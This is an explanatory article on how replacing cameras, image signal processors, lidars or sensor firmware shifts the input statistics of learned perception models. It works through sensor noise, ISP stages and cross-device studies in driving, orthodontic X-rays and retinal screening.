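# Input shift from replacing cameras, image signal processors or sensor firmware

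## How cameras and lidars produce a model's input

A learned perception model is a neural network that uses sensor data to estimate, for example, where the cars are in a street or whether an X-ray shows a tumour. Its developers train it on data from particular cameras, scanners or lidars (laser rangefinders that map their surroundings in 3D). Later, someone may replace the camera, retune the processing that turns its readings into a picture, or update the firmware (the software inside the device that controls capture and on-board processing). The same scene then produces different numbers. This is called input shift, a change in the statistics of the data a model receives while the task and the model stay the same. It can reduce accuracy even when the pictures look normal.

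In *Automated Generation of Transformations to Mitigate Sensor Hardware Migration in ADS*, von Stein, Wang and Elbaum (2024) trained a network to predict a steering angle from an image, using 145,521 images from the windscreen camera of a simulated car. With that camera, the car completed every test road. They then compared one view of the road with what three replacement cameras would have recorded: one with a shallower depth of field, one with lower resolution and one with a fisheye lens. For the same view, the network produced a very different steering angle with each new camera.

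Those replacement cameras existed only in software, but companies have made similar swaps in real vehicles. Von Stein and colleagues list several, including Waymo's move to a different type of shutter and Tesla's change of colour filters between versions of its Autopilot hardware. Kian, Brooks-Lehnert and Hirakawa (2025) point out in *Cross-Camera Module Training of Raw Sensor Data-Based Automotive Machine Vision* that carmakers also fit different camera modules across models and model years.

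### From light to numbers

A lens focuses light from the scene onto the sensor, blurring each point slightly. The sensor is a grid of semiconductor elements called photodiodes, usually one per pixel, that convert photons into electrical charge. A photodiode measures the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover each one with a red, green or blue filter. The usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of two green filters, one red and one blue. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), the sensitivities of these filters are specific to the sensor's make and model. Different sensor models can therefore give different readings for the same brake light before any software has run.

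The camera reads out its grid of pixels a row at a time, amplifies each pixel's voltage and converts it to a whole number, as *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) describes. The amplification, which photographers know as the ISO setting, brightens a dim picture but also multiplies any noise already in the signal. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) lists heat in the sensor and imprecise digitising as further sources of noise. The digitiser's bit depth sets how many brightness levels it can record, with 256 levels at 8 bits and 1,024 at 10 bits. These digitised readings, before any colour, noise or tone processing, are the raw image.

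Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues, in *Dirty Pixels* (2021), put this whole path into one line. With *s* for the light arriving from the scene, it reads:

raw image = clip( α · Poisson(A*s* / α) + Normal(0, σ²) )

The matrix A covers lens blur and the recording of only one colour at each pixel. The Poisson term describes the random arrival of photons, which makes dim areas grainier relative to their brightness. The value of α grows as the light falls and the camera turns up its gain. The normal term, with spread σ, describes noise from the electronics. Clipping sets everything brighter than the sensor's maximum to that maximum, so any detail there is permanently lost. Diamond and colleagues estimated α and σ by photographing charts of grey patches. A different sensor generally needs different values for A, α and σ.

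An image signal processor (ISP), which may be a chip or a program, turns the raw image into a finished colour picture. *ISP4ML* (Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a software ISP with the typical stages. It reduces noise, subtracts the constant offset that a sensor reports even in darkness, and scales the colour channels so that white objects look white. Tone mapping then redistributes the brightness levels, mostly to brighten the shadows. Demosaicing estimates each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, colour correction converts the sensor's own colours to standard ones, and a final brightness curve, called gamma, adjusts the picture for display.

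Usually the device also compresses the picture, and other software resizes it to fit the network. The only input to MobileNet, a small image classifier common in these experiments, is the resized picture, typically 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.

Engineers can rarely change the sensor without also changing the ISP. White balance works on the camera's own raw colours, so even *CCMNet* (2025), a white-balancing method designed for new cameras without retraining, relies on colour matrices calibrated for each camera.

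### A lidar pulse

A lidar supplies its own light by firing a short laser pulse in a known direction, and a detector times the echo. If the echo returns after time *t*, the surface is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds therefore comes from a surface about 30 metres away. The distance and direction fix a point in space, and the strength of the echo gives that point an intensity value. Many thousands of pulses produce a point cloud, the set of 3D points that the model receives.

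A lidar's on-board software also affects the point cloud. It sets how strong an echo must be to be recorded, which echo to keep when a pulse grazes a leaf and then hits a wall, and how to correct intensity for distance. A lidar with more beams, or the same lidar with new firmware, can therefore produce a different point cloud of the same street. *S2S-Net* (2025), a paper on vehicles that pool their lidar data, describes the gap between sensor systems in that setting as mostly unstudied and notes that developers cannot train a model on every sensor it might be used with.

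### Same scenes, different distribution

One formula covers cameras and lidars alike:

x = P(S(scene))

Here S is the sensor with its optics, P is the processing, and x is the array or point cloud that reaches the model. We write p(x) for the distribution of inputs the model receives over months of use. This distribution depends on S and P as well as on the mix of scenes. Replacing either S or P therefore changes p(x), even if the car drives the same streets and the correct labels for the objects in them stay the same.

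Hansen and colleagues sampled 25 pictures from each category of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared the pixel values of these same pictures at three points along the ISP. Most of the raw values were close to black, with a long tail of brighter ones. After full processing, the values were spread fairly evenly across the range.

Hansen and colleagues also varied S by simulating how two commercial sensors would have recorded ImageNet. A MobileNet trained on raw images from one sensor scored 53.9% on that sensor and 31.7% on the other. With an ISP tuned to each sensor, switching sensors lowered the score by only 4.3 percentage points. An ISP can therefore cancel much of the effect of a sensor change if someone tunes it to do so. They also checked their method against 4,000 real raw photographs and found similar differences between ISP settings, but those photographs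 all came from one of the two sensors.

The model can't adjust for new hardware by itself because it is a fixed function of x. If the images get darker, the new sensor may be gathering less light, or it may be dusk. If the new camera at noon and the old camera at dusk produce the same array, the model must return the same output for both, because the array is its only input. An engineer who knows about the swap can correct the brightness, but the model receives no record of which S and P produced its input.

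Two cameras seldom produce identical arrays, and images carry traces of their origin. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 encoders, which are networks that convert an image into a list of numbers. They masked 95% of each photograph to hide most of the subject, then trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoders' output. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier exceeded 20% accuracy with every encoder trained on paired images and text, and 30% with some of them.

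This does not help the deployed model, because the classifier needed labelled examples from every manufacturer. Ramos and colleagues found that the traces can push a prediction towards the right answer or away from it, depending on how camera and processing settings correlate with the subjects of the comparison images.

In *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* (2010), Saenko, Kulis and colleagues photographed the same office objects with a webcam and a digital single-lens reflex (SLR) camera. A classifier built on webcam images fell from 34% accuracy to 14% on SLR images, and one built on SLR images fell from 31% to 25% on webcam images. They attributed this shift mostly to the cameras. *DeCAF* (2013) later reported that features from a deep network removed some of the difference between webcam and SLR images.

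Published figures for a "sensor gap" can mislead because the phrase often covers more than S and P. Strictly, the cross-sensor gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on the sensor its developers trained it for and its accuracy on another sensor. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports an average drop of 19.6% in detection accuracy under a similar name, but only the placement of the cameras changed. *Homeward* (2026) describes robots that fail after someone bumps, remounts or swaps a camera, and its remedy is to restore the old viewpoint. Moving a camera changes which part of the scene reaches the sensor, so it requires different remedies from a new colour filter.

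Comparisons between public datasets have a related weakness. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018) observes that two well-known sets of street images look visibly different despite similar weather, times of day and regions. This suggests a camera effect, but the two sets also show different streets. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with several camera rigs to isolate the effect of camera geometry.

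### What happens to the model's answers

Most classifiers and detectors output a score, usually between 0 and 1. Whoever deploys the model picks a decision threshold, the score above which an output counts as positive. The effect of an input shift depends on whether the model still ranks cases correctly and where the scores now lie relative to that threshold.

A new sensor or software update sometimes shifts a model's scores without changing their ranking. Suppose a model scores three scans with tumours at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and three healthy scans at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.50, it classifies all six correctly. A new detector then raises every score by 0.10. The tumour scans still rank above the healthy ones, but one healthy scan now scores 0.55 and triggers a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.60 corrects the error. A mammography software update had a similar effect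 on a screening model.

Thresholds can also fail to transfer between ordinary cameras. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), a study of software that detects covering of or tampering with security cameras, reports that thresholds set on one camera were too conservative on a second, while thresholds set on the second could produce more false alarms than permitted on the first. The test does not separate the effects of the cameras' hardware from those of other differences between them.

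In other cases the ranking itself gets worse. Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard measure for object detectors. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one well enough, commonly by half. Lowering the score threshold lets the detector find more of the real objects but also admits more false ones. Average precision is the share of detections that are correct, averaged over all thresholds, and mAP is its mean over the types of object. Adding the same amount to all scores therefore leaves mAP unchanged, so a team that tests a new camera by mAP alone would miss the false alarm in the example above.

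Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, simulated cameras and city scenes so they could change one camera property at a time. Networks trained and tested on monochrome images of the same bit depth reached an average precision of 0.79 for cars, whether the images were 8-bit or 10-bit. The network trained on 8-bit images scored only 0.62 on 10-bit images, although these hold finer detail than its training images. Networks also did about equally well across a range of gamma curves when the training and test curves matched, but poorly when the curves differed much. In these cases, the test images still contained the information, but in a form the network had not learned to use.

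At other times the information is missing. Diamond and colleagues show that conventional ISPs discard detail that classifiers need in very low light, and in Liu and colleagues' simulations detection generally got worse as pixels grew larger and fewer. Retraining can adapt a network to a new brightness curve, but it cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded or the ISP discarded.

Changing the sensor sometimes has almost no effect on a model's performance. When Liu and colleagues switched between monochrome sensors and two kinds of colour filter at 10 bits, average precision stayed between 0.786 and 0.795 in every combination of training and testing. They tested only cars, and suggest that the results might differ for traffic lights.

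Average accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, mounted five phones in front of a screen, photographed the same pictures with each and ran one fixed MobileNetV2 on the photos. Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on every phone, but for 14–17% of the pictures the model classified at least one phone's photo correctly and another's incorrectly. For example, it labelled an iPhone's photo of a backpack "pillow" and a Samsung's "backpack". Some of this disagreement is ordinary noise, since repeated shots with a single phone also produced different answers, though much less often.

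The absolute accuracies mean little, because rephotographing pictures can itself change accuracy. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) used one camera and the same 20 source images, and raised average accuracy from 54% to 88% by printing the images larger and zooming in. The comparison between phones is more reliable, since all five photographed the same screen.

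### Why nobody notices

Engineers call this kind of failure silent because no step raises an error. The software between camera and model typically checks that a file opens and that the array has the right dimensions. Pictures from the new camera pass these checks, and the network computes an output as it would for any array of the right shape.

Inspecting the pictures by eye is not much help either. Cidon and colleagues saved the same raw photos in different file formats and got images that look almost identical but receive different labels from a model. ISP tuning makes this more likely. Diamond and colleagues explain that manufacturers adjust the processing until human experts see no unpleasant artefacts. This removes the differences a viewer would object to and leaves the others. A noise filter may remove ugly coloured speckle along with fine colour detail that a model could have used.

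Some swaps cause a fault that developers see the first time they run the system. When Tesla went from black-and-white to colour cameras, the number of values per pixel changed, and a network built for one value per pixel cannot take three without modification. But if a new camera has the same resolution and three colour channels as the old one, the program runs as before, and the first sign of trouble may be a change in how often the model raises an alarm.

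## What changes when the image sensor is replaced

For a single pixel, a simpler formula than the one for the whole image shows the sensor's own settings:

reading = round( clip( black level + gain × electrons + noise ) )

A pixel's reading is the number of electrons in its photodiode multiplied by the gain, plus the black level. The gain is the number of units the reading rises per electron, and it combines the pixel's conversion gain (volts per electron) with the amplifier and digitiser settings. The black level is a constant offset that keeps noise in a dark scene from pushing values below zero. A replacement sensor rarely matches the old one in all three.

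### One grey wall, two sensors

Replacing a sensor can change pixel values even when the scene and lighting stay the same. For example, two hypothetical sensors pointed at a grey wall might both collect 4,000 electrons per pixel from the same patch. Sensor A has a gain of 0.25 units per electron and a black level of 64, so its output is 64 + 1,000 = 1,064. Sensor B has a gain of 0.5 and a black level of 168, so its output is 168 + 2,000 = 2,168, about twice as high.

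The noise doubles along with the signal. Photons arrive at random, so around an average of 4,000 electrons the count varies from pixel to pixel by about √4,000, or 63. This shot noise is about 16 units on sensor A and 32 on sensor B. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same on both sensors, but the first layer of a network adds and subtracts neighbouring readings with fixed weights, so noise and real edges both produce differences twice as large on sensor B.

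An engineer who knows both sets of figures can undo this by subtracting 168, halving the result and adding 64. If the software instead keeps subtracting the old black level of 64, every reading from sensor B will be 104 units too high. That is an error of 5% in the bright patch, but in a shadow with 100 electrons the software computes 154 instead of 50. White balance then multiplies the excess along with the signal. If it multiplies red by 2 and blue by 1.5, the excess becomes 208 in red, 104 in green and 156 in blue, and the shadows turn purple.

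Clipping is harder to repair. If both sensors digitise to 12 bits, no reading can exceed 4,095. Sensor A reaches that limit at about 16,100 electrons and sensor B at about 7,850. A bright cloud that produces 10,000 electrons per pixel reads 2,564 on A but 4,095 on B. Anything brighter also reads 4,095 on B, so the cloud becomes a flat white area.

Bit depth changes both the scale and the fineness of the readings. If sensor B covered the same range with 10 bits, the grey patch would read 542, and one unit would stand for eight electrons instead of two. Software that still divided by 4,095 to get values between 0 and 1 would produce an image at a quarter of the proper brightness.

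Electronic noise matters mainly in low light. Suppose one sensor adds 2 electrons of noise per reading and another adds 6. At a signal of 4,000 electrons, shot noise is so large that the difference is negligible. At 20 electrons, the total noise is about 5 electrons on the first sensor and 7.5 on the second. A team that compares the two cameras only in daylight will miss this difference.

So far both sensors have collected the same number of electrons, but real sensors seldom do. A pixel 2 micrometres wide has less than half the area of one 3 micrometres wide. If the two are otherwise equally efficient, the smaller pixel collects about 1,780 electrons when the larger collects 4,000, and its signal-to-noise ratio is 42 instead of 63. Multiplying the smaller pixel's readings restores the brightness but does not remove the extra noise.

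A sensor's dynamic range is the range of brightness it can record in one image, from its noise floor to its clipping point. How much of the output scale the image fills also matters. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026), a paper on running small networks in hardware beside the camera, describes a camera whose frames span only a narrow band of grey levels, unlike the frames the network was trained on. On dashcam frames degraded to the same contrast, the network scored 47.7% on one test and 67.0% on another. Adding a circuit that stretches the contrast before the frames reach the network raised both scores to about 78%, which shows that the frames still contained much of the detail the network needed. The same circuit slightly lowered accuracy on images that already used the full range.

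### Colour, detail and motion

Each colour filter on a sensor passes a broad band of wavelengths, and the bands overlap. The red reading therefore includes some green light, in a proportion that differs between sensor models. The ISP's colour correction, usually a 3×3 matrix, can only approximately undo this. Two paints that give identical readings on one sensor may give different readings on another, in which case no such matrix can make the two sensors' readings match for both paints.

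The effect of a change in resolution depends on how the software prepares each frame for the model. If the software shrinks every frame to a fixed size, a sensor with more pixels gives a slightly cleaner and sharper input, because shrinking averages several readings into one. If it cuts out patches at full resolution, a pedestrian who used to be 40 pixels tall may now be 60, so the network receives larger shapes than it was trained on.

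The type of shutter affects how moving objects appear in the image. A rolling shutter exposes rows one after another. If each row starts 30 microseconds after the one above it, the bottom of an object 500 rows tall is recorded 15 milliseconds after the top. An upright post that crosses the image at 1,000 pixels per second then leans by 15 pixels. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, so the post stays upright. Still scenes look the same with either shutter, so a test that uses only still scenes will miss this difference.

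Hansen and colleagues note that manufacturing variation alone can alter the statistics of raw images, so even two units of the same sensor model can differ.

### Camera changes in driving fleets

The camera swaps that von Stein and colleagues list for driving fleets involve several of these properties:

| Company | Old camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | rolling shutter | global shutter |
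| Waymo | pinhole lens | fisheye lens |
| Argo, surround cameras | 1920 × 1200 pixels | 2048 × 1550 pixels |
| Argo, front stereo cameras | 2056 × 2464 pixels | 2048 × 1550 pixels |
| Argo | landscape orientation | portrait orientation |
| Tesla, Autopilot 1 to 2 | black and white | red, green and blue |
| Tesla, Autopilot 2 to 2.5/3 | red and clear filters (RCCC) | red, clear and blue filters (RCCB) |
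| Level 5 / Woven Planet | stereo depth accurate to 100 m | stereo depth accurate to 60 m |

A new hardware generation can raise the pixel count of some cameras and lower that of others. In the Argo entries, the surround cameras have 38% more pixels and the front stereo cameras have 37% fewer.

Some entries are better sourced than others. Von Stein and colleagues cite Waymo's own page for its open dataset and, for Argo, the papers that introduced the two Argoverse datasets. These sources are first-hand, but they describe the cameras behind published data and may not cover every car in service. The two Tesla entries rely on a third-party website, TeslaDriver.net, and they conflict. One lists red, green and blue cameras for Autopilot 2, while the other lists RCCC sensors, in which three of every four pixels have no colour filter and the fourth is red. An RCCC sensor gathers more light than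 a Bayer sensor but can't distinguish green from blue.

None of the entries includes accuracy figures from before and after the change. Von Stein and colleagues tested PreFixer, their method for converting new images into the old camera's style, only in simulation. Other studies are more useful for measured losses between sensors.

### A network moved from one sensor to another

The two-sensor experiment by Hansen and colleagues, most of them at the chip designer Arm, comes close to isolating the sensor's effect. To simulate what each sensor would record, they ran the imaging process backwards on ImageNet photographs. Their software first removed the display brightness curve and widened the range of brightness to resemble a real scene. It then simulated three exposures. For each one, it mixed the colours as the sensor's filters would, undid the white balance, and kept only one colour per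 pixel. It added the black level and both kinds of noise, and merged the three exposures into one raw image. The figures for colour mixing, white balance, black level and noise came from measurements of real sensors.

When a MobileNet trained on simulated images from ON Semiconductor's AR0231 was tested on simulated images from Sony's IMX290, its accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points with a tuned ISP and by about 22 without one. The larger drop is about 41% of the original accuracy. The paper gives it as 21.8 points in the text and 22.2 in the table, a difference too small to affect the conclusion. The abstract puts the ISP's benefit at 17.5 points, which matches the text (21.8 minus 4.3).

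Most of the 22-point fall probably comes from the mismatch between the two sensors rather than from the IMX290's raw images being harder to classify. In the same paper, Hansen and colleagues trained and tested MobileNets on raw images from the IMX290 alone, and accuracy was on average only 7 points below that of networks with a full ISP.

The smaller loss applies only when the ISP is tuned to the new sensor. Hansen and colleagues did not test a new sensor with an ISP still tuned to the old one, which is what a company gets if it replaces the sensor without changing the software. They also tested in only one direction, with one network, and their simulation left out differences in lens, resolution and shutter.

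The gap has also been measured only in simulation, because all the real photographs came from the IMX290. On those photographs, the largest MobileNet classified only 7.65% of images correctly when they were raw and 14.95% when they were processed with the full ISP. Hansen and colleagues attribute these low scores to poor lighting and heavy noise.

The experiment dates from 2019, and later work has used real cameras. *UniISP* (2026) reports 32.1 mAP on low-light photographs from a Nikon camera after training on a Sony, against 38.4 after training on the Nikon, though the two sets of photographs also differed in size. This loss of about 6 points was measured on a different task and with a different metric, so it can't confirm either of the Arm figures, but it shows that the problem persists beyond the small networks of 2019.

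### Seven X-ray machines

Orthodontists plan treatment from side-view X-rays of the skull, marking points such as the tip of the chin and measuring the angles between them. In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Deep Learning Architectures for Cephalometric Landmark Detection*, Özcan and Allaf (2026) tested how well neural networks place these points on X-rays from a machine they weren't trained on. They used Aariz, a public collection of 1,000 X-rays from seven machines. For each machine, they trained a network on images from the other six and tested it on images from the one left out. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

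On familiar machines the network's points were on average about 2.72 mm from the correct position. On the machine left out of training, the average error was 4.95 mm. For comparison, a senior and a junior orthodontist marking the same X-rays differed by 0.53 mm on average, and the usual clinical limit is 2 mm. The averages hide large differences between machines:

| Machine left out | X-rays | Error on familiar machines (mm) | Error on this machine (mm) | Ratio |
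|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart3D | 59 | 2.67 | 1.89 | 0.7 |
| Hyperion X5 | 143 | 2.76 | 2.86 | 1.0 |
| Veraviewepocs 2D | 177 | 2.92 | 4.85 | 1.7 |
| ProMax 2D | 41 | 2.65 | 4.88 | 1.8 |
| ART Plus | 366 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 2.0 |
| Rotograph EVO | 79 | 2.41 | 6.55 | 2.7 |
| ProMax with ProTouch | 135 | 2.82 | 7.94 | 2.8 |

The network did better on the Smart3D than on the machines it had trained on. Its error nearly tripled on the ProMax with ProTouch but was much lower on the other ProMax, so a familiar product name is weak evidence that the network will perform well.

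Özcan and Allaf compared the two columns of errors with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which considers the direction of each difference and its rank by size. They got p = 0.078, meaning that if leaving a machine out made no difference, a pattern at least this lopsided would occur about 8% of the time. With only seven machines, small changes in the data can shift the p-value. The same test on the averages in the table gives p = 0.047, or 0.078 if the Hyperion X5 counts as a slight improvement, as it was in at least one of the three runs. Neither value is enough to establish whether unfamiliar machines are worse in general. The results for the best machine and the two worst are more reliable, because they barely changed between runs.

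That stability rules out luck in training as an explanation, but differences between the patients may still have contributed. Özcan and Allaf report no patient who was X-rayed on two of the machines. If one machine was in a clinic that treated more difficult jaws, its images would produce larger errors regardless of its detector. Each X-ray machine also has its own tube, geometry and processing, so these results apply to replacing a whole machine, not just its detector.

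### Why comparing datasets does not isolate the sensor

Most published comparisons also have this problem, because clinics, staff and patients usually differ along with the cameras, and any of them can change a model's score. Suppose a model detects 98% of severe cases and 80% of moderate ones on every camera. It would detect 89% of cases in a hospital where half are severe, but about 82% in a screening van where one in ten is severe. Comparing the two sites by camera would show a 7-point gap, even though the model performs equally well on both cameras.

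Özcan and Allaf also tested their networks on a second collection, ISBI 2015, which has 400 X-rays from one machine. The network from the seven-machine test had an error of 2.67 mm on Aariz and 8.67 mm on ISBI. The 6 mm increase is well over twice the average increase for a left-out machine within Aariz. The collections differ in equipment, patients and labelling. The reference points in ISBI come from one senior clinician, while those in Aariz are the average of two people's marks. Özcan and Allaf estimate that labelling accounts for only a few tenths of a millimetre of the increase, but they could not separate the effect of the machine from that of the patients.

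The model that scores best on the current equipment may not be the best choice after the equipment is replaced. Of four networks tested, the most accurate on Aariz had an error of 2.47 mm there and 11.13 mm on ISBI. The least accurate on Aariz went from 3.04 mm to 7.73 mm, the smallest error of the four on ISBI.

Studies of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease screened for with photographs of the retina, have the same problem. Tang (2026), in *From Canon to Nikon*, trained classifiers on Canon photographs from a Brazilian collection and tested them on Nikon photographs. Tang measured the chance that a model scores a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. For diabetic retinopathy, this barely changed, from 0.940 to 0.946. For haemorrhage, it fell from 0.804 to 0.569, though with wide margins of error. More of the Nikon photographs were also of inadequate quality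 (18.6% against 8.8%), mostly because they failed to cover the right part of the retina. That may have as much to do with the operator as with the sensor, and Tang states that the data can't separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality.

A result in Tang's appendix supports the same conclusion. When one type of classifier for grading the severity of retinopathy was moved to the Nikon, its score for agreement with specialists fell from 0.69 to 0.53. Another type, using the same image features at the same resolution, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. Because the direction of the change depended on the classifier, the camera alone can't explain the drop.

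Excluding ungradable photographs can hide a difference between cameras. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022) ran one algorithm on images from eight kinds of camera in Thailand's national screening programme. On photographs that specialists could grade, it detected between 89.7% and 98.7% of disease, depending on the camera, with no clear link to resolution. The figure was 93.5% for the oldest design, which had 2 megapixels, and lowest for a 12-megapixel model. But 43% of the 2-megapixel camera's photographs were ungradable, compared with 6% of the 12-megapixel model's. Patients with ungradable photographs were also eight years older on average, so the cameras may not account for the whole difference. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the ideal test would photograph the same patients with different cameras.

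Without such a design, even large differences are hard to interpret. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (Aduriz-Lorenzo, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called DRISTi on photographs from four makes of camera. The system correctly cleared every eye without significant disease on one camera but only 86% on another, though the paper describes its performance as consistent. Each camera contributed fewer than 200 photographs, and the anonymised data contained no patient details, so nobody can check whether the groups were alike. The paper also cites an earlier evaluation by Tufail and colleagues, in which one system's detection rate for the most advanced disease was 100% on some cameras and 80% on another.

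Laboratory tests can go wrong in similar ways. Yuan and colleagues rebuilt another group's set-up for photographing printed pictures, as closely as the published description allowed, but with a different camera. With automatic exposure, classifiers averaged 28% accuracy on the original group's photographs and 54% on the new ones, for the same 20 source pictures. This 26-point difference cannot confidently be attributed to the camera, because the original description left out details of the printing, and larger prints and more zoom had an even bigger effect on a single camera. Exposure had a comparable effect, with accuracy in the rebuilt set-up averaging only 31% over 27 manual exposure settings. A careless choice of settings on one sensor can therefore lower accuracy as much as the switch between the two sensors in the Arm simulation.

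### The same eyes on different cameras

A few studies have photographed the same people with several cameras. Doğan, Bilgin and colleagues (2024), in *Head to head comparison of diagnostic performance of three non-mydriatic cameras*, recruited 900 people with diabetes at a hospital in Turkey and used two desktop cameras and a handheld one. They kept the screening software, EyeCheckup, unchanged throughout. It detected the following shares of people with more than mild retinopathy:

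| Camera | Detected | Sensitivity | Healthy or mild cases correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canon CR2 AF | 110 of 115 | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Topcon TRC-NW400 | 99 of 104 | 95.2% | 96.5% |
| Optomed Aurora (handheld) | 114 of 126 | 90.5% | 97.2% |

The software missed about twice as large a share of cases with the handheld camera, but the numbers are small and the margins of error overlap. The analysis covered 704 people for the Canon, 585 for the Topcon and 845 for the Aurora, and these groups only partly overlap. Staff also had to widen the pupils of 31% of people for the Canon and 78% for the Topcon. The specialists who decided who had the disease worked largely from Canon photographs, which may favour that camera.

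The developers had trained EyeCheckup on images from all three cameras, so the study shows that a model can perform similarly on different sensors when its training covers them. It doesn't show how EyeCheckup would perform on a fourth camera, so it provides little evidence about the effect of an unexpected replacement.

In *Camera Adaptation for Fundus-Image-Based CVD Risk Estimation*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate a person's risk of heart disease and stroke from retinal photographs taken with one Topcon camera. They then photographed 227 patients with two other cameras, another Topcon and a portable Mediwork, which gave 415 pairs of images. With the Topcon estimates treated as correct, the Mediwork estimates had an R² of 0.36, where 1 would mean that both cameras gave identical estimates. The mean squared difference between the two cameras' estimates was therefore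 64% as large as the variance between patients. If two people are photographed with different cameras, much of the apparent difference in their risk could come from the cameras.

Higher accuracy on the original camera's images did not improve agreement between the two new cameras. A version of the model that also learned to predict age, sex, smoking and diabetes had a slightly higher R² for the risk score on the original camera's images (0.564 against 0.559), but its agreement between the new cameras was only 0.16.

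Lin and colleagues had no medical records for these patients, so they could not tell which camera gave the better estimate. They also report no repeat photographs with the same camera. Two photographs of the same eye differ slightly in focus and framing, so some of the disagreement would have appeared without changing the camera.

The Rotterdam Study, a long-running population study, has used seven Topcon devices since 1990. When the use of two devices overlapped, staff photographed the same eyes with both at one visit. *Retinalysis-Vascx*, a paper on software that measures the blood vessels of the retina, uses eight such pairs of devices to check whether the measurements agree. The software measures vessel widths in pixels, and the number of pixels across the same vessel depends on the camera, so the researchers first corrected the widths with a scaling factor for each device, calculated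 from the paired photographs.

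## What changes when the image signal processor is replaced or retuned

A camera's pictures can also change while its sensor stays the same, because the manufacturer may fit a different ISP or an engineer may retune the existing one by changing its settings. Cidon and colleagues cite press reports that phones of the same model may contain different ISPs. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a study that uses phone photos to measure how cloudy water is, lists software updates among the possible reasons two phones give different results.

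### What each step does to the pixels

Most ISPs perform the same basic steps, but not always in the same order. The ISP that Hansen and colleagues simulated removes noise first, while *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw images, lists denoising after tone mapping. Each step works on the output of the one before, so errors can build up.

The ISP usually starts by subtracting the black level and correcting for the lens, which delivers less light to the corners of an image than to the centre. If a corner receives half as much light, the ISP doubles the readings there, which also doubles the noise. If a retuned ISP corrects the corners less strongly, pedestrians look darker as they move towards the edge of the frame, and a network trained on evenly lit images may give them a lower confidence score. Many ISPs also straighten lines that the lens has bent.

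Demosaicing, which fills in each pixel's two missing colours, is hardest at edges. Suppose a red pixel lies just on the dark side of a vertical edge, and green is 20 on that side and 200 on the other. Three of the pixel's four green neighbours read 20 and the fourth reads 200. Simple averaging gives the pixel a green value of 65, while a method that follows the edge uses only the neighbours above and below and gives 20. Simple averaging therefore leaves a faint coloured fringe along the edge. This matters most for thin lines and small, distant objects, because they are mostly edges.

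White balance removes the colour of the lighting. Under a warm lamp, a grey wall might read 0.30 in red, 0.20 in green and 0.10 in blue, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying red by 0.67 and blue by 2 brings all three to 0.20. But the ISP has to estimate the colour of the lamp from the picture. One method assumes that the average colour of the scene is grey, and another that the brightest patch is white. If a red fire engine fills the frame, the first method makes it duller and the second may leave it unchanged. A network that uses colour to read a traffic light or assess a rash could produce different outputs for the two versions.

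The colour matrix then converts the sensor's own colours to standard ones. Each output colour is a weighted sum of all three inputs, for example:

red out = 1.6 × red − 0.4 × green − 0.2 × blue

A reddish pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets a corrected red value of 0.64, or 0.57 with milder weights of 1.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so a grey pixel keeps its value, and an engineer who checks the new matrix only on a grey chart will see no difference.

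Denoising averages neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter, a common type, gives most weight to neighbours with similar values, so it preserves strong edges. If it mainly averages pixels that differ by less than around 10 units, a boundary between 100 and 160 survives, but a texture that varies between 98 and 102 becomes nearly flat. That variation may have been noise, or it may have been detail in fur, asphalt or the grain of a tissue sample. Stronger denoising removes texture that networks often use to distinguish materials.

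Up to this point, twice the light gives twice the value. The tone curve changes that by brightening the shadows to suit human vision. In its simplest form it raises each value to a power:

output = 255 × value^(1/γ)

A linear value of 0.10 becomes 0.351 with an exponent of 1/2.2, or about 90 out of 255. With an exponent of 1/1.8 it becomes 0.278, or about 71. (The sRGB standard, which most screens use, has a slightly different formula that gives 89.)

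| Linear value | Exponent 1/2.2 | Exponent 1/1.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 31 | 20 | 11 |
| 0.10 | 90 | 71 | 19 |
| 0.40 | 168 | 153 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 230 | 225 | 5 |
| 1.00 | 255 | 255 | 0 |

A new tone curve can darken the shadows and still produce a picture that looks acceptable on a screen. It shifts the network's input values by different amounts in different parts of the range, so adding a constant can't restore them. An engineer who knows both the old and new curves can convert one picture into the other almost exactly. Local tone mapping is harder to undo because it brightens each region separately, so the same input value can produce different outputs in the sky and in the road.

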